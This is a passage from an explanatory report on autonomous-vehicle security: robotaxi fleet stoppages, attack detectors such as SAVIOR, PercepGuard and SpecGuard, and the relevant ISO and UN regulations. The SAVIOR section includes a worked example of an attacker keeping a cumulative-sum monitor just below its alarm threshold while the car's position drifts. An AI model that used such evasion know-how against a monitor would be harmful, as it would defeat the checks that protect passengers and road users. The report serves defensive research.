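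In 2023, a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel used an even simpler method. Its members put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, and the cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. This deliberate attack on cars in commercial service needed no technical knowledge. A car with a strange object on its bonnet probably should not drive off, so staying still was a reasonable safety measure even though it gave the protesters what they wanted.

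### The San Francisco power cut

Accidental failures have stopped far more robotaxis at once than any known attack. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that answers came late, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

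Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to California's utilities commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although some were due to ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

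The remaining stops still caused serious trouble. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

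The city struggled to reach Waymo. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars also lost their mobile connection when the network failed. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, and the available evidence doesn't show how much a lost connection added to them.

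#### Why the queue grew

Two months after the power cut, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That can work because the agents answer individual requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and on a normal day few cars need help at once.

If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. When 50 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut makes 400 cars send a request in the same minute, the last one waits nearly three minutes. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long an answer takes.

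The waiting cars can then lengthen the queue by holding up traffic, which creates confusing situations for other robotaxis and may lead to more requests. Stanford CIS observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another. Remote staff might have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there need less confirmation. Both changes should help in another power cut, but a flood or an earthquake would raise different questions. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic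 failures.

An attacker could exploit the same bottleneck without breaking into a car or a computer. If enough cars simultaneously met something they could not interpret, remote staff would fall behind. There is no public report of such an attack, and it would be much harder to organise than placing a cone on one car's bonnet.

### Stoppages in 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system malfunction", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger's screen showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

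Police reported no injuries. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (July 2026) describes several collisions in which other drivers rear-ended stopped robotaxis. It also reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop in place. Baidu has not confirmed this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (September 2026) reports that the company had still not published a cause, although some cars had returned to Wuhan's outlying districts in August.

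If the report about the cloud platform is right, the stoppage was a fleet-wide common-cause failure. Each car may have followed its safety rule correctly, but the rule depended on a platform they all shared. The link to that platform would also be an attractive target, because interrupting it might stop the whole fleet without deceiving any sensors. There is no evidence that anyone did so in Wuhan.

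After the Baidu outage, China suspended new permits for self-driving vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). A draft national standard, described in the 凤凰网 article, would require a car to handle an unstable connection using its own equipment, without relying on remote assistance.

Other stoppages had more ordinary causes. Clark's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes how Waymo cars got trapped in holiday traffic and some ran out of charge. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service during heavy rain on November 18, after cars had stopped in flooded streets and blocked junctions.

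The floods show how hard it is to choose the right amount of caution. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and another later did the same in Atlanta. A car that enters deep water endangers its passengers, but one that stops at every large puddle can block a street. An attacker who wanted to exploit either error would have to know how much water makes the software stop the car.

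### Where and how the car stops

Whether a stop is safe depends on where the car stops. Stopping in a quiet side street is usually harmless, but stopping in the middle lane of a ring road can cause a collision. Pulling over is better in most places, but this requires working sensors, a reliable position estimate and a gap in the traffic. A car that has just detected a fault or an attack may not have all three. For example, if its position estimate is wrong, it could mistake a traffic lane for the hard shoulder.

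A car could reduce this problem by keeping simpler backup equipment for the last few hundred metres, or by using only the sensors still judged reliable. It could also slow down first and decide where to stop afterwards. Slowing down gives other drivers more time to react and causes little disruption if the alarm is false, which matters for detectors that sometimes flag normal driving as an attack.

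Many companies rely on remote staff at this point. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven American companies, found that several design their cars to seek a minimal risk condition, usually at the side of the road, if the cars cannot reach remote staff in time. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot estimate how large an emergency each company could handle.

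Communication delays also differ. Most of the companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. A car travelling at 30 mph covers nearly 7 metres in half a second. Delay matters more when someone is driving the car remotely than when a stationary car is waiting for advice. Tesla said its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, whereas Waymo's agents only give advice, which the car can reject.

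The companies all said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the Markey report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Authentication would not have stopped the agent's message, because it came through the proper channel. An intruder with access to an agent's account could send equally wrong advice, and the car would have to recognise the danger from its own sensors.

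## Detectors designed to recognise attacks

A car can detect a well-made false input only by comparing it with something the attacker does not control. Researchers have compared inputs with the laws of motion, the behaviour of objects over time and the readings of other sensors. Guardauto's guards look for traces of an intruder inside the computer, whereas these detectors examine the data, so they can also detect a false signal that enters through a sensor.

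The comparison often works because false objects and positions tend to move in ways that real ones would not. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that many attackers cannot control a false reading precisely or keep it going from one frame to the next.

### Predicting the vehicle's motion

Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system. For example, a car that steers left at a given speed has to turn left at a predictable rate. *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) turned this idea into a detector based on "control invariants", which combine a vehicle's physical properties, its control program and the laws of physics. The paper applied the detector to eleven robotic vehicles, including drones and a ground rover, and it detected false sensor readings, false motor commands and altered control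 settings.

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, used a more accurate model of motion. For a ground vehicle travelling at speed *v* with its front wheels at angle *δ*, the model predicts

turning rate = (*v* / *r*) sin *β*, where tan *β* = *r* tan *δ* / (*r* + *f*)

Here *r* and *f* are the distances from the centre of gravity to the rear and front axles. If both are 1.4 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with its wheels turned 2 degrees should turn about 7 degrees per second, so a gyroscope reading of zero would be suspicious.

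A single mismatch proves little, because sensors are noisy and the model is imperfect. SAVIOR therefore keeps a running total *S* of the mismatches:

*S*(*t* + 1) = max(0, *S*(*t*) + error − *b*)

This is the rule behind LD3, the lane-marking check, with the allowance *b* set slightly above the usual error. Suppose *b* is 0.3 metres, the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 1 metre, and an attack begins at the fourth reading:

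| Reading | Error | Calculation | New total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0 + 0.1 − 0.3 | 0 m | No |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 0 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 m | No |
| 3 | 0.2 m | 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 | 0 m | No |
| 4 | 0.7 m | 0 + 0.7 − 0.3 | 0.4 m | No |
| 5 | 0.7 m | 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.3 | 0.8 m | No |
| 6 | 0.7 m | 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 | 1.2 m | Yes |

Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on a simulated drone, a real drone, and a model car that followed a line with its camera. SAVIOR detected a false satellite position on the drone after 0.2 seconds. On the car, it took 0.1 seconds to detect a false image that shifted the line by half a metre. SAVIOR caught nearly all attacks on the drone with a false-alarm rate below 2 percent. The researchers' version of the control-invariant method could catch nearly all of them only with a false-alarm rate of about 40 percent. Results on the model car were similar.

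#### An attacker who knows the rule

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold, the current total and *b* can keep the total from crossing the threshold. In the example above, the attacker could begin with an error of 1.3 metres, which raises the total to exactly 1 metre, and then add 0.3 metres at every reading, which keeps the total there. If each prediction starts from the last false reading, the position is wrong by 4 metres after ten readings, without an alarm.

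The best defence against this attacker is a more accurate model, because smaller errors in normal driving allow a smaller *b* and a lower threshold. Quinonez and colleagues tested this kind of attack, which few others had done. When they falsified a drone's altitude for 20 seconds, the older method raised no alarm and the drone crashed. With SAVIOR, the attacker could cause only a small deviation, and the drone then returned to its proper height.

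Accurate models are harder to maintain outside a laboratory. In simulation, gusts of wind moved the drone and caused false alarms until the researchers added wind-sensor data to the model. A car's behaviour changes with its load, tyres and road grip. A check adapted from drones and small robots did little better than guessing in LD3's tests, so SAVIOR's results on a model car are weak evidence about full-size cars. A detector also cannot use a model of the car's own motion to check whether a pedestrian in the camera image is real.

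### Checking how objects move

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks objects around the car. It is designed to catch attacks that make a camera system misclassify an object. For example, an attacker might mount a screen on the back of a van so that the car behind detects a person and brakes.

The camera system draws a box around each object in every frame and assigns the object a category. PercepGuard reads only the position, height and width of the box in successive frames. Its neural network, trained on ordinary traffic, predicts the object's category from this sequence. If the camera system labels an object "person" but the box moves like a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Five frames (0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second) are enough.

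An attacker who knows about PercepGuard can try to change the shape of the box as well as the label. A tall, narrow box that stays in the middle of the image could be a pedestrian in front of a stationary car. It could not be a pedestrian if the car is travelling at 40 mph. Man and colleagues therefore added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, then tested attackers who could also falsify those measurements:

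| Sensors the attacker controls | Knows about PercepGuard | Speed data used | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No | No | 100% |
| Camera | Yes | No | 86% |
| Camera | Yes | Yes | 99% |
| Camera and lidar | Yes | Yes | 98% |
| Camera and speed sensor | Yes | Yes | 85% |
| All three | Yes | Yes | 73% |

The rise from 86 to 99 percent may not come from the speed data alone, because the tests without it used recorded road videos and the tests with it used a simulator. The simulated results still show that detection depends heavily on a measurement the attacker cannot alter. The car's own speed helped more than the lidar's measurement of relative speed, which PercepGuard can partly infer from how quickly a box grows or shrinks.

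Detection also depends on the size of the altered area. These attackers could change a patch of 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 image. When Man and colleagues let a simulated projector alter everything except the sky, PercepGuard without speed data caught only 42 percent of attacks.

They also ran tests in a car park and on a campus street, driving behind a vehicle that had a 40-inch screen on its back or images projected onto it. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. It caught every attack designed to evade it, apparently because the attackers could not control the shape of the boxes as well on the road as in a simulation.

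PercepGuard needs a bounding box to examine, so it cannot help when an attack hides an object completely. It would probably also miss the error if the camera system mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign, since both stand still. An attacker may also be able to avoid detectors that need several suspicious frames. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a projector attack called SLAP that switches on and off in short bursts to do this.

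#### Newer detectors

Newer work has done more to broaden the idea than to test it on cars. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PhySense*, combine several kinds of reasoning to detect wrongly labelled objects, and stress that the check must be fast enough for a moving vehicle. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two detectors on the QCar, a small research vehicle. One looks for abnormal data and detected an attack that blinded the depth camera. The other checks the perception software against a stored digital fingerprint and detected tampering. However, blinding a camera is a crude attack, and the fingerprint check cannot detect a false image because it examines only the software.

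Such detectors are still needed alongside sensor fusion, which compares sensors mainly to produce one good estimate and may average a disagreement away. Khan, Islam and Hasan identify a lack of defences that take account of consistency between sensors as a major gap in research on perception attacks. They also criticise the field for testing too little in the real world and over too short a time.

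### Driving on after an alarm

Recovery methods are meant to keep a vehicle under control without the falsified sensor. *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an early method on six robotic vehicle systems, including a real drone and a rover.

Avoiding an immediate crash is not enough if the vehicle then flies into a building or leaves its permitted area. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, therefore trained a backup controller to follow rules such as staying 5 metres from obstacles and within a set boundary. The recovery has four steps:

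1. A separate detector raises an alarm and identifies the falsified sensor.
2. SpecGuard stops using that sensor and estimates its readings from data recorded before the alarm, a model of the vehicle's motion and the remaining sensors.
3. The backup controller steers the vehicle.
4. The normal controller takes over again when the detector reports that the attack has ended.

During training, the backup controller competed against a simulated attacker that learned when and how strongly to attack. The reward depended on how well the vehicle followed each rule. For example, the vehicle lost points gradually as it approached an obstacle, which taught the controller to turn away early. The controller broke no rules with this graded reward, but with a reward that recorded only whether a rule had been broken, it broke rules in about 25 percent of cases even without an attack.

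In simulation, SpecGuard recovered from 92 percent of obvious attacks and 90 percent of attacks designed to avoid detection. The five older methods recovered from 38 to 46 percent of the obvious attacks and 17 to 43 percent of the others. SpecGuard had no collisions, even when recovery failed. A real drone and rover each ran 20 missions under attack, and the recovery rate was 90 percent for the drone and 100 percent for the rover. The researchers injected the false readings through software in both sets of tests.

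These results don't carry over easily to cars. Dash and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle finished within 5 metres of its destination, but a car that is 5 metres out of position could be in the opposite lane. They excluded advanced attacks on lidar and radar, as well as false images projected for cameras. SpecGuard failed to prevent rule violations in about 14 percent of cases when an attacker falsified one sensor, and in 24 percent when the attacker falsified two at once.

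SpecGuard also depends on the detector, whose accuracy Dash and colleagues did not measure in this study. If the detector misses an attack for several seconds, the recorded data may contain false readings, and recovery would start from the wrong position.

### False alarms across a fleet

If a detector raised one false alarm in every 1,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 20 hours a day, would cover 60,000 hours and have 60 needless interventions daily. If the fleet also encountered one real attack a month and the detector caught it, about 1,800 of the month's 1,801 alarms would be false, and staff who investigated them would soon expect every alarm to be false.

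Published detectors seem to be far from this level. The road videos used to develop and test PercepGuard last almost 18 hours and contain about 130,000 objects, or 7,300 an hour. PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5 percent of the ordinary objects in its test. At that rate, a car would have about 365 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. This is a rough estimate, because Man and colleagues tested only some of the objects, and a car could ignore alarms about objects far from its path. But even if the false alarm rate were a hundred times lower, the car would still have more than three an hour.

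Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or waiting for more evidence, but this lets a careful attacker do more without being detected. They can also require two detectors to agree, but then an attacker needs to evade only one of them. Both detectors may also raise the same false alarm, for example if heavy rain disturbs the camera and lidar.

Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of driving. If the true rate is one per 1,000 hours, there is still a 5 percent chance (e^−3) of seeing none in 3,000 hours. A detector therefore needs to run for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to support the claim that its rate is below one per 1,000 hours. Academic teams rarely have that much data.

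### Choosing a response

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the car does next:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Weakness during a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a person | Distraction, or more work for remote staff | The person may react too late |
| Ignore one sensor | Less information for a while | The car may ignore the wrong sensor |
| Slow down | A short delay | The false data remain |
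| Stop | A blocked lane or a rear-end collision | Stopping may be the attacker's aim |

A weak alarm justifies only a mild response, because 60 brief slowdowns a day would hardly affect a large fleet, but 60 stops in traffic could cause accidents.

Ignoring a false sensor lets the car continue normally, but a disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is false. The outlier test in localization, for example, can discard accurate lidar positions. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes that the car make a small manoeuvre when it is unclear which sensor to trust. The system chooses the manoeuvre to move the estimates from different combinations of sensors as far apart as possible. This could identify the false sensor faster than waiting, but a car in a narrow lane has little room for such manoeuvres.

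#### RAIL

RAIL adjusts its response to the level of risk. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed it to look for three signs of trouble. These are a difference between the planned and actual path, a short time to collision, and lidar readings unlike those in normal driving. It gives each sign a value *r* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, and combines them:

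risk = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁)(1 − *w*₂*r*₂)(1 − *w*₃*r*₃)

If the risk is high enough, RAIL chooses a protective action, such as limiting speed, braking more or restraining the steering, and blends it with the original command. Suppose the driving software requests an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and the protective action is to brake at 2. If RAIL gives the protective action a 75 percent share, the car brakes at 1. A human can override RAIL at any time.

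Wasif and colleagues say that one strong sign is enough to raise the risk. But the weights must add up to 1, which limits the effect of each sign. With equal weights, one sign at its maximum produces a risk of only 0.33, and all three at their maximum produce 0.70. The threshold would have to be below 0.33 for a single sign to trigger a response.

In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the researchers altered steering or acceleration commands by up to half their full range in a five-second burst every 30 seconds. RAIL completed 68 percent of the drives, and 34 percent of the attacks succeeded. When false lidar readings made an obstacle appear 4 metres ahead, RAIL completed 80 percent of the drives, and 11 percent of the attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the car crashed or left the road within three seconds of the end of a burst, so a needless stop, the most obvious effect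 of a false obstacle, did not count.

The attacks followed a set pattern and did not adapt to RAIL. The car used a learned driving policy and a simplified lidar with 72 beams, so the experiment did not test RAIL in a complete driving stack. LD3's trial on a full-size chassis was closer to real conditions but covered only errors in position.

### The argument over production use

No one seems to have publicly demonstrated an attack detector like these in a production car, perhaps because carmakers have good reasons not to use them. Fitting a detector to every model and keeping it accurate as tyres, sensors and software change would probably cost more than the computing power it needs, and each false alarm would annoy a customer or delay a passenger. Computing power is probably not the main reason, since SAVIOR used about 2 percent of the model car's processor time and 5 percent of the drone's,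 though SpecGuard needed 14 to 15 percent on its small vehicles.

The attacks also seem to be rare. No public report describes a criminal using sensor spoofing to crash a self-driving car, and many published attacks fail outside the conditions in which researchers designed them. A carmaker could reasonably spend its money on better sensors and emergency braking, which also prevent ordinary accidents.

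The opposing argument is that nobody outside the companies knows how exposed their cars are. Researchers have tested few attacks against sensor fusion, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues stress that fusion does not guarantee security. DiffSign's posters fooled the sign displays of two production cars. The lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack might look like an ordinary malfunction. Bulusu explains that attackers can make false readings resemble normal noise, and that many systems that control physical machines record too little to show afterwards what went wrong.

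The case for letting these detectors control a car is still weak because their false-alarm rates are too high or unknown. It is much easier to justify running them silently, so that they record alarms without changing how the car behaves. A fleet of 3,000 cars could collect 3,000 hours of results in one hour of driving. The records would give a realistic false-alarm rate and might reveal attacks that companies now mistake for faults.

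## What production vehicles and the rules for them cover

In the abstract of their 2020 paper introducing Guardauto, Cheng and colleagues state as a general fact that a "lack of runtime protection" is helping to keep self-driving cars off the road. In the body of the paper, they argue more narrowly that most published defences protect one device or one communication channel and few protect the whole driving stack. They based this on earlier research and tested their own system on Autoware, but did not examine a production car.

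The strongest public evidence about production cars comes from outsiders who test them. A maker's own description is weaker because the maker chooses what to describe. A legal requirement shows what the maker has to demonstrate to an authority, which may be quite different from what the car does on the road. If nothing is public about a protection, the car may lack it or the maker may be keeping it secret.

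### What the makers disclose

Waymo says that two computing systems in its cars run the full driving workload in parallel and that either can take over from the other, Fox News reported in August 2026. If the secondary computer detects a failure in the primary one, it can bring the car to a safe stop. The car also has backup brakes, redundant steering hardware and separate power sources for critical systems. Elon Musk said at Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019 that a Tesla would keep driving if one of its computer's two chips failed. There seems to be no published outside test of either design.

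A safety report from Waymo (2020) has separate sections on the safe stop and on cybersecurity. In a longer account of its safety methods, published a month later, Waymo (2020) places cybersecurity in the "hardware layer", together with sensors, computers and fault detection, and puts hazard analysis and scenario testing in a separate "behavioral layer". An intruder in the computer fits the hardware layer, but a printed false sign fits neither layer very well, because the hardware works normally and someone has caused the bad behaviour on purpose.

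The layer that checks each planned trajectory could limit the damage from such a sign, but Waymo presents it as a check on its own model and has published no results for it under attack. Waymo aims for an "absence of unreasonable risk", according to its *Safe to deploy* (2025), and uses a safety case to document and test whether its daily safety practices achieve this. That standard leaves room for judgement about attacks that nobody has carried out on a public road.

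Tesla's known protections include duplicated chips, signed software and a warning when all three front cameras fail. Mobileye has published its rules for safe distances and promotes a design it calls True Redundancy, in which one perception system uses only cameras and another uses radar and lidar. This separation should make some sensor attacks harder, though Mobileye developed it mainly to handle ordinary perception errors.

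Baidu's open-source Apollo code contains the Monitor and Guardian modules, but the company's robotaxis may run different software. Nvidia supplies computers and software to other companies, so the protection in a particular car depends partly on which functions the carmaker turns on.

Makers tend to describe fault protection by listing equipment, such as a second computer or a second set of brakes. They usually describe security less specifically, which makes it hard to tell what the car would do during an attack.

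### Standards for faults, weak designs and attacks

Several standards from ISO, the international standards organisation, cover different reasons a car might miss a stop sign. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The most serious hazards get level D, for which the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 20 hours a day, would take about four and a half years to drive that many hours.

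The standard also sets a deadline for detecting and handling each fault, based on how soon it becomes dangerous, as in the watchdog example.

The hardware target does not work for attacks. Engineers can measure how often a given type of memory chip loses a bit, but an attacker chooses when to attack and can repeat a successful method on every car of the same model.

ISO 21448 covers functions that perform badly although nothing has broken, such as a detector that misses signs in low sun. It excludes cyberattacks. If a car mistakes a mural for a speed limit sign, the error falls under ISO 21448, unless someone designed the mural to cause that error, which makes it a security problem. The image is the same either way, so a better recognition model would help in both cases, but different teams may be responsible for them.

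Under the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, engineers identify what an attacker could damage, trace the possible routes, and rate both the harm and the difficulty. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. An attack like FusionRipper, which needs a false position accurate to a few centimetres, might get a low feasibility rating, but an attack using a printed poster would be hard to rate that low. The standard does not prescribe particular technologies, so two makers could both comply even if only one detects spoofing while the car is moving.

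ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on the safety of AI components, including their training data. It mainly covers unintended errors, so deliberate poisoning is still largely a matter for security engineers. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* brings some of these subjects together in guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It also outlines cybersecurity considerations, but it exempts systems already in use or under development when it appeared.

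### Assessing a risk and detecting an attack

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) turns security engineering into a condition of sale in the countries that apply it. UNECE is the United Nations commission that hosts the world forum for vehicle rules. Britain's approval authority notes in Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434. They include three duties that are easy to confuse:

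- **Assess.** The maker must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment. It has to consider every threat listed in the regulation's Annex 5 and any other relevant risk.
- **Protect.** The maker must reduce the risks it has identified, using measures in proportion to them, and test those measures before approval.
- **Detect.** The maker must equip the vehicle type with measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks, support the maker's own monitoring and preserve data for later analysis.

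The first duty can determine how much the others achieve. The approval authority tests a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks that the assessment rated high. If a maker rates satellite spoofing as unlikely, it can justify weaker protection, and the authority has less reason to test that protection. The authority can refuse approval if the assessment leaves out a listed threat, but judging whether a rating is too low is much harder.

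The regulation requires attack detection but doesn't set a time limit for it, a maximum rate of false alarms, or what the car must do after an alarm. A fault under ISO 26262 has a deadline in milliseconds, whereas the regulation's security monitoring rules require the maker to respond to threats within "a reasonable timeframe" and to report to the authority at least once a year.

This difference matters because successful FusionRipper attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. Records that reached the maker an hour later could help engineers protect other cars, but the attacked car might already have driven off the road. The word "prevent" suggests that logging alone is not enough, although each authority has to decide what is enough.

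Zenzic (2022), a British legal report, identified the same gap in the rules, which required makers to assess and reduce risks but did not prescribe particular technologies in detail. The report argued that lasting protection might require cars to make automated decisions in real time to reduce the risk or fail safely. Regulation 155 permits such a system but doesn't clearly require one.

### The threat list in Annex 5

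Annex 5 covers false satellite navigation (GNSS) signals, giving "GNSS messages" as an example in its entry on false messages. The matching measure is that the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives".

Taken literally, this requirement was difficult to meet because ordinary satellite signals carried no authentication that a car could check. In January 2023, an expert from SAE International argued that the list should leave out satellite messages until the technology was in wide production use, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Its *UN R155* (2023) records that the forum approved revised spoofing examples that June by 35 votes to none. The current text still includes satellite messages. Galileo's authentication service has since made the requirement more realistic.

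The list covers sensor attacks only in part. One entry is "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which could include aiming a laser at a lidar. But the measure listed for it is to apply security controls to systems with remote access. That suits a wireless key better than a lidar, which has to accept light from outside.

Another entry covers manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The measure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. This may not cover someone who shines a laser at a sensor from the roadside, since they have not gained access in the usual sense.

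The annex's most useful suggestion for sensors is to compare data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, which is the principle behind LD3 and PercepGuard. The annex says only that such a comparison "could" help. The suggestion appears in a group of entries about tampering with monitoring systems and falsifying records such as mileage, and the annex does not repeat it under sensor interference.

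Annex 5 does not mention cameras, lidar, adversarial patterns, written commands or poisoned training data. A poisoned model might fit a general entry on hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". Whether the regulation covers printed patterns is arguable, because its definition of cybersecurity refers to threats to "electrical or electronic components". A maker could say that a sticker on a stop sign threatens no component. An authority could reply that the sticker prevents the car's computer from performing its function, and that the maker must consider any relevant risk, listed or not.

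The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), an assessment by the European Union's cybersecurity authorities, takes the broader view. It states that the list explicitly includes "manipulation and spoofing of sensor inputs", and that makers must show that they detect, prevent and monitor such attacks. This goes further than the wording of Annex 5. The assessment also attributes the phrase "manipulation of sensors and perception data" to the regulation, but the current text does not contain it.

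The assessment is not binding, but it could influence how authorities apply the rules. It examined 107 risks and ranked 14 as the most serious. These include adversarial techniques used against driving software and interference by a hostile country during a model's training. A vehicle maker would now find it harder to argue in Europe that a printed adversarial pattern is irrelevant.

Annex 5 sets stronger requirements for attacks that resemble ordinary computer intrusion. Makers must employ measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access, and to detect and recover from attempts to flood a vehicle network. These requirements come close to a duty of run-time protection. For false messages on an internal network such as CAN, however, detection measures only "should be considered".

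### New rules for automated driving

The world forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) that they contain the same technical requirements but enter national law in different ways. UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise one another's approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, has to pass into each country's own law and also suits countries where makers certify their own cars.

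Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on July 30, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both sets of rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The maker presents a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, instead of meeting a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reports that the rules also rely more on the maker's safety management and on monitoring cars in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

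This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it lets the maker and the assessor decide much about how to address attacks. A safety case could include false-alarm rates and tests with spoofed sensors, or mainly describe the company's security process. AUTOCRYPT says the rules treat cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulation 155. If so, the rules probably add little to the existing duty to detect attacks while the vehicle is driving, but they require a data recorder, which could help investigators recognise an attack afterwards.

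Officials are still working out the details. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal for guidance that would have makers report any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, not only a compromised unit. It would also delete a separate entry for a manipulated control channel. The UN's cybersecurity group discussed remote operation at a meeting in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records a British proposal from the same month to extend Annex 5 to risks involving operators. The extension could matter for an attack through a remote agent's account.

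European Union rules for fully automated vehicles already require makers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime.

The United States and China do not belong to the UN agreement that covers Regulations 155 and 185, so the UN rule they can adopt is the global technical regulation. NHTSA sought public comment on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* to help form the American position. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule equivalent to Regulation 155 requires them to show an authority that a car can detect attacks.

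China is moving towards more specific requirements. Its representative told a UN meeting in January that a corresponding national rule builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft standard that would make cars cope with an unstable connection on their own sets out how a car must behave during a failure. It would help whether the connection failed by accident or someone blocked it.

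### The evidence for each threat

In the table, "tested" means outsiders tried an attack or a false command on a production car, "declared" means a company described the protection, and "law" refers to Regulation 155. Protection that was tested may have failed or worked. "Nothing public known" does not mean the protection is absent.

| Threat | Internal check that applies | What the check misses | Evidence of production protection |
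|---|---|---|---|
| Bit errors | Error-correcting memory, duplicated computers | Some triple flips; false input sent to both computers | Declared: Tesla and Waymo |
| Crashes | Watchdogs, backup computer | A process that sends false data on time | Declared: Waymo's second computer can stop the car |
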